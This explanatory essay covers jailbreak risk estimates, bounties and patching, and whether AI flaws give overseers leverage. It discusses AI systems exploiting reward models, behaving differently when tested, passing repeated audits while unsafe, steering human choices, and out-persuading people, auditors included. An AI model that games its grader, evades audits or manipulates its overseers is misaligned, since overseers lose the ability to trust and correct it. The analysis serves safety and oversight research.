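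Anthropic's newest classifier showed one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries. If we treat that vulnerability as a type seen once, the same reasoning gives each further query about a 0.0005% chance of finding another. A million more queries of the same quality would have a 99% chance of finding at least one. Because this estimate is based on a single event, it could easily be several times too high or too low.

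All of this assumes that later attempts resemble the earlier ones, and the public may break that assumption in several ways:

- People learn from replies and from each other, which raises their chance of finding something new.
- People copy. If 4,000 of the red team's 5,000 attempts had been copies of one popular text, only about 1,000 would have explored anything, and the estimate should be nearer 1.2%. Players in Tensor Trust often reused attacks in this way.
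- Most users aren't trying to break the system, so an average public attempt may be much less likely to find anything than a tester's.
- The system changes. A patch or a new feature can create weaknesses that no earlier attempt could have found.

The estimate also depends on what the red team counts as a type of attack. If a colleague classes all 12 rare attacks as variations on common ones, the estimate falls to zero even though the system hasn't changed. A sensible owner would calculate the estimate under both a broad and a narrow definition, and would keep testing if it is high without taking a low estimate as proof of safety.

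### Buying time after release

Owners also need ways to limit the damage from exploits that testing misses. One is staged release, in which a small group gets the system first. Suppose one attempt in 100,000 finds a serious exploit and the full public makes a million attempts a day. There is an even chance that someone finds it within 100 minutes. If only 1% of users have access, the same number of attempts takes about a week, which gives the owner much more time to notice and respond.

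A limited trial delays access for everyone else, and competitors may not wait. It also works only if the early users report or reveal what they find, and someone who discovers a valuable exploit during the trial has an incentive to save it for the full release.

A standing bounty gives people who find flaws a reason to report them. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the new maximum is for exceptional critical findings. Competitions have become regular too. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) puts the prize money for the October 2026 relaunch at $300,000. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan held its prompt injection competition in five rounds between January and August 2026, and has added a three-week bounty for attacks on agents in the form companies sell them.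 Repeated rounds are useful because they test new models against people who remember earlier ones.

A bounty program needs people to read the reports as well as money for prizes. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) describes how the code-hosting site split its bounty into a public and a private scheme. A private scheme cuts down on worthless reports but brings back the problem of choosing the right few people in advance. Bounties also can't match the profit from every exploit. The Peraire-Bueno brothers took at least $20 million from trading bots, over a hundred times OpenAI's top reward.

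Rapid patching shortens the time an exploit works once the owner knows about it. Anthropic did not update its classifiers during the public challenge, but noted that it could in real use. However, a hasty patch may block harmless requests. The classifiers that Sharma and colleagues prepared for deployment added 0.38 percentage points to the share of ordinary requests refused and 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The newest version flags 0.05% of ordinary requests. Patching cannot protect a model whose weights anyone can download, because attackers can keep using the old copy.

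The owner has to notice an exploit before patching it. Anthropic suggests watching for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers. This should work fairly well against people still searching for a jailbreak, since participants in the public challenge averaged almost 900 chats each. It is less likely to catch someone who pastes in a jailbreak that works the first time. Agents are harder to monitor, because an attack may leave no trace in the reply the user sees. The full record of the agent's actions would show it, but few users will read such a long record.

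Owners and researchers can also slow the spread of exploits by not publishing the text of attacks. Dziemian and colleagues released only 95 attacks, all of which had worked on one open model and failed on every closed one. They gave each developer the attacks on its own models, and gave the full collection to the British and American government institutes. They had good reason to be careful, because the attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the competition, also worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. But withholding the rest means that most outside researchers can't check the results or use the attacks to build better defences. Nasr and colleagues printed shortened examples of their attacks, arguing that developers who never see strong attacks will keep trusting defences that don't work.

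## Do exploitable flaws give human overseers leverage over capable AI?

Red teams look for weaknesses so that owners can repair them, but an overseer might also want to keep a weakness in reserve. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, gave a superhuman Go program nine extra stones and still beat it. If a very capable AI system acted against the people responsible for it, a similar flaw might give them leverage, meaning the practical ability to stop, correct or constrain it.

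### The hopeful argument

The argument has four premises:

- A system can be better than any human at a task and still have simple flaws.
- People can learn to use such flaws.
- Copies of a system share its flaws, and similar systems often do too.
- Overseers can keep a frozen copy and test it as often as they like.

If all of this is true, overseers could find a flaw in private, practise on the copy and save the exploit for an emergency.

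KataGo is the clearest case of a superhuman system with a simple flaw. Go programs should have been unusually hard to exploit, because they are built to withstand an opponent and their search should catch many mistakes. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the team that attacked KataGo, explains that they chose Go partly for this reason. The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* says its writer had been "utterly certain" that these programs understood basic ideas such as liberties. But the evidence comes from one game, and other systems that people have exploited, such as Anthropic's AI shopkeeper, were not superhuman at their jobs. Flaws aren't inevitable either, since a program can play noughts and crosses perfectly.

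People can learn to exploit flaws, though not always easily. Pelrine needed only a few games of trial and error to adapt the ring trap to Leela Zero, another Go program, but by the forum post's estimate he plays Go about as well as an international master plays chess. The journalists who emptied the AI shop needed no technical skill. Overseers might therefore need specialists to exploit some flaws but not others.

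Identical copies have the same flaws, so one exploit might stop a thousand copies of a misbehaving system. Systems from different developers can share flaws too. In the comments on the forum post, the Go researchers mention two older weaknesses that were once widespread among Go programs: the Flying Dagger opening and the ladder, a long zigzag chase across the board. They suggest that similar training methods may produce similar mistakes. Language models also share weaknesses, since the same attacks worked on agents from several companies.

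Overseers' greatest advantage is probably that they can test a frozen copy of the system. A developer can restore an AI system to the same state after every attempt, whereas a human opponent who loses to a trick remembers it. The search that found the ring trap depended on the system staying the same between attempts.

### One attempt, in the right place

Most people who have exploited automated systems could fail without serious consequences. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts against one patched version of KataGo, and he lost only a game when an attempt failed. An overseer facing a dangerous system might get one attempt, and a failure could alert the system to it.

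In Go, an attacking program that nearly always beat KataGo won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, which it had never practised against. At that rate, it would have a 72% chance of winning at least once in 20 games, but an overseer may not get 20 attempts. Overseers could make their failed attempts in advance, on a frozen copy of the AI. This would help if the emergency closely resembled the practice, but otherwise an exploit that worked nearly every time in testing could fail when it was needed.

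A program, not a person, found the Go attack. Overseers can use search programs too, and a developer can also use the system's weights, which the Go researchers did not. But their search used up to 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training, and the same share would be very expensive for a leading language model. The researchers had also considered cancelling the run shortly before it succeeded.

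It is uncertain whether people could have found the ring trap on their own. One participant in a forum discussion guessed that it would have been among the first 1,000 ideas that Go players thought of, and that each idea would take about a week to test. At 40 hours a week, that is about 40,000 person-hours, or ten weeks for a hundred players. The guess benefits from hindsight, because players now know that rings are worth trying. But KataGo's years of public use are only weak evidence against it, because large, vulnerable rings rarely occur naturally. David Wu, KataGo's creator, estimates in *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that they appear in fewer than one in 1,000 games.

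A flaw must also help overseers control the AI. The ring trap beats KataGo at Go, but it can't make the program stop running. Jailbreaks come closer, because they can change a language model's behaviour across many subjects. But getting a model to do something harmful that it would otherwise refuse is weak evidence that an overseer could stop a model that was already doing something harmful. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, the computer scientist Huan Zhang says the Go results might superficially suggest that people will keep important advantages over AI for some time. He thinks the more important lesson is that "we do not fully understand the AI systems we build today".

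### Patches and moving targets

Owners tend to repair the flaws they know about. One commenter on the forum post welcomed the Go attack because researchers who can detect a weakness can also remove it. An overseer who wanted to save a flaw for emergencies would have to leave it unrepaired, and somebody else might find it.

Flaws may persist anyway. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports in *Securing AI* that patches for machine-learning systems often fix a flaw only partly, and can be expensive or reduce performance. The forum post left open whether KataGo had one or two bugs that more training could remove, or so many flaws that a new attacker could always find another. Later experiments suggest the second, since all three defences that researchers tried lost to new attacks. Adam Gleave, who led that work, told Scientific American that if researchers can't fix the problem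 in a domain as simple as Go, there is little prospect of soon fixing similar problems in chatbots.

A flaw that survives a patch is of limited help to overseers, because they can use it only if they know how to exploit the patched system. Pelrine relied on new computer searches to learn how.

The frozen copy may also behave differently in tests than the system does in use, because the same rule can produce different behaviour when the inputs differ. Current language models can sometimes tell that somebody is testing them, so an exploit that works in every test might still fail in an emergency. A system that learns or keeps notes during use is even harder to predict, because it may recognise a trick the second time.

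Developers can reduce these problems by making tests realistic, keeping the deployed system frozen and clearing its memory between tasks. But overseers have to arrange all this in advance, and if they can freeze and reset a system, they already have considerable control over it, whether or not they know of an exploit.

An exploit has to get past all these obstacles at once. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a system has a simple flaw, a 50% chance that overseers find it, a 50% chance that it survives until they need it, a 30% chance that it helps in the emergency and a 60% chance that it works on the only attempt. If each figure assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, the overall chance is

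0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 ≈ 4%.

If overseers had time to try ten unrelated exploits with the same odds, the chance of success would rise to about a third. These numbers are invented, but they show how a plan can be unreliable even when each of its premises is fairly plausible.

### Outsiders can use the same flaws

If overseers can halt a system with a strange sequence of inputs, so can a blackmailer who learns the sequence. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* gives critical infrastructure and automated trading as examples of areas where attackers would have a motive. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* predicts that very capable systems will attract governments and other well-resourced attackers, some with AI systems of their own. Attackers could then trick even an AI system aligned with its owners' interests into doing them serious harm.

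The essay also estimates when researchers might solve this problem. Its standard for a solution is low: attackers must be unable, in practice, to cause a catastrophe by exploiting AI systems. A trick that regularly won someone 10% more in a trade would be acceptable. The authors put the chance of reaching this standard before transformative AI at 20%, the chance of reaching it afterwards at 45%, and the chance of never reaching it at 35%. ("Transformative AI" usually means AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did.)

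These were subjective guesses from March 2023. If they are right, there is an 80% chance that the first transformative systems will be exploitable. That supports the hopeful argument, but it also worried the people who made the guesses.

### An AI system can exploit its grader

Flaws can weaken oversight even before a system's release. People can't read every answer an AI system gives during training, so developers often use a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. They train the reward model on human ratings, then adjust the main system toward answers that score well. If the reward model overrates some kind of bad answer, this process will tend to produce more of it, even if the main system has no intention to cheat. A reward model that developers rarely update is close to a fixed policy, and the main system tries a very large number of answers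 against it.

Reward models have given high scores even to gibberish. A common safeguard subtracts a penalty when the main system drifts too far from how it behaved before this stage of training:

training score = reward model's score − β × drift.

Drift measures how much more likely the system has become to give a particular answer, and the penalty subtracted from the answer's score is β times the drift. Suppose a clear answer scores 7 with a drift of 5, and a gibberish answer scores 10 with a drift of 40. If β is 0.1, the clear answer wins by 6.5 to 6. If β is 0.05, the gibberish wins by 8 to 6.75. A very large β would keep out the gibberish but would also prevent the system from learning much.

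People can correct the reward model by rating the bad answers and retraining it. The essay warns that the main system may find flaws faster than people can correct them, or may learn to fool the people too. In one example, training produced a system that only appeared to grasp an object.

The essay's authors rated this risk for several ways in which developers use one model, the helper, to train or check another.

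| What the helper does | Main system's ability to exploit it | Main system's incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scores answers, as a reward model does | Medium | High | High |
| Helps people judge work that is too hard for them alone | Medium | High | High |
| Provides behaviour for the main system to imitate | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Works with copies of itself to produce better answers, which the main system learns from | High | Low | Medium |
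| Audits the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The ratings are subjective, but the reasoning behind them is sound. A system scored in training on how well it pleases the helper has a constant incentive to exploit the helper, while one trained only to imitate examples has much less.

Some researchers think the danger from reward models is overstated. They argue that a reward model only has to judge correctly the kinds of answer that the main system currently gives. When the system finds a trick, people can rate some examples and repair the reward model. Exploitation then makes training more expensive, because it takes more human ratings, but not necessarily more dangerous.

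This is a strong reply for work that people can judge. In the worst case, training would move from one trick to the next and produce a useless system, which its developers would notice. The reply is much weaker for work too complicated for people to check. Raters might not recognise the trick, and their new ratings could reward it.

Repeated audits give an unsafe system more chances to pass. A developer is unlikely to discard a very expensive system because it fails one check, and will probably change the training and test it again. If an unsafe system has a 5% chance of passing each test, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten.

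Using several graders or audits can help if they have different weaknesses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes how AI safety researchers increasingly combine several methods because each one can fail, and asks whether the methods would fail together. Suppose each of three graders misses 10% of tricks. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.1% of tricks will fool all three, but if they all miss the same tricks, 10% will. Even independently trained systems can share a weakness, as when several Go programs misjudged the same positions in the ring trap.

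### Programs that steer people

A capable AI system could also look for flaws in its overseers. People are harder to practise on than programs because nobody can reset them or make them repeat a task a million times. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) solved this problem by training a neural network on records of people doing a simple task until it could predict their choices. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to steer this substitute, and tested the adversary on new people.

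In one task, 157 people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw whether they had won a small reward. Before each choice, the adversary set which squares would give a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the session, so neither was better overall. People still picked the adversary's target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that equal rewards might suggest. The adversary rewarded the target often at first, then assigned the other square's rewards to rounds in which the person was unlikely to choose it, so people rarely saw them.

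In another task, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and do nothing when they saw a rare one. People made an average of 11.7 errors in 350 rounds when the adversary chose the order of the shapes, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The difference is small, but the adversary controlled only the order and had no information about how each person was doing.

The third task was an investment game with ten rounds. In each round, a person received 20 units and could invest any number of them. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to pay back. A version trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously at first, sharply reduced its payments later and paid nothing in the last round. It was using strategic teaching, the method people used to beat programs in the duopoly experiment. A version with a different goal used its influence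 to make the final earnings more equal.

These experiments show that a program can find repeatable weaknesses in human choices without practising on people directly. They don't show that it could manipulate an expert making an important decision, since the participants earned 40 cents plus small bonuses and the adversary controlled the rewards or the order of events. The weaknesses were specific to people. The adversary trained to steer people got a simple learning algorithm to make the desired choice only 55% of the time, while one trained against that algorithm did so 73% of the time.

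People and machines may share some weaknesses. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports that image changes designed to mislead neural networks also biased people's choices between nearly identical pictures, even when the pictures stayed on the screen until people answered.

### AI against expert persuaders

Overseers usually decide after reading explanations and arguments, so an AI system's ability to persuade may matter more than its ability to arrange rewards. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text. The table gives the change in agreement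 relative to people who had chatted about something else.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary people | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Topics a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
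| Elite debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The lead in the last row comes from the second experiment alone, so it isn't exactly comparable with the others.

The coaching directly tested how quickly experts can learn from a machine. The debaters could talk to the AI, see its instructions, review their old conversations and see what it would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could easily have been chance. Pelrine also learned from a program, but its games revealed a weakness in KataGo, while the debaters were trying to match the AI at something it did well.

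Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from speed and volume. It wrote an average of 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. This suggests that overseers could gain some practical leverage without relying on a secret flaw, by restricting how much an AI system writes to them and how fast. But the restricted system was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world.

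Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people were largely unable to tell them apart. In the fourth experiment, the AI raised more than three times as much for charity as professional fundraisers did, about 21 pence per person from a £1 bonus compared with 7 pence.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading is reassuring for political opinions, but less so for an auditor, who might approve a system on the same day as the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this risk to auditors but did not test it. Someone with the time and training to check an AI system's claims could be much harder to persuade than a member of the public in a 14-minute chat.

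### Can people learn a model before its replacement arrives?

Overseers also need time to learn a system, and companies now replace their models quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that Neon, released in November, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. If the first came at the start of that period, the average gap between releases was about 16 days. Constantin's *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (2026) reports that Neon also replaced an earlier model, Argon, in Google's Gemini app.

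The table shows how many new models would be released at this pace in the time people took to do some well-documented things.

| What people did | Time | New models at one every 16 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed every level of Anthropic's public jailbreak challenge | 6 days | Fewer than 1 |
| Carried a family of jailbreaks from Reddit or Discord to prompt-sharing websites | 23 days on average | About 1 |
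| Disclosed the first flaw with a demonstrated exploit in a new software release | 110 days (median) | About 7 |
| Spread the ring trap from the first research paper to a YouTube lesson | About 5 months | About 9 |
| Used KataGo without any known discovery of the ring trap | About 3 years | Almost 70 |

Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) implies an average gap of about five weeks between releases. At this pace, overseers could find quick exploits in time but would probably miss those that take longer to find. The pace is unusually fast and may not last. The article also reports that a larger model, promised for June, had still not appeared in early September.

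Old jailbreaks often still work on a new model, so some of what people have learned remains useful. Artificial Analysis rated Neon only one point above its predecessor, 61 to 60. Models with similar scores may have different flaws, but overseers can check this quickly by having a program rerun all the exploits they have saved.

Finding new flaws takes longer, though overseers can divide some of the work. Anthropic's newest classifiers underwent 1,736 hours of testing, which fourteen people working eight hours a day could match in 16 days. But one tester took 30 hours to find the only serious vulnerability, and 30 people working an hour each would probably not have found it.
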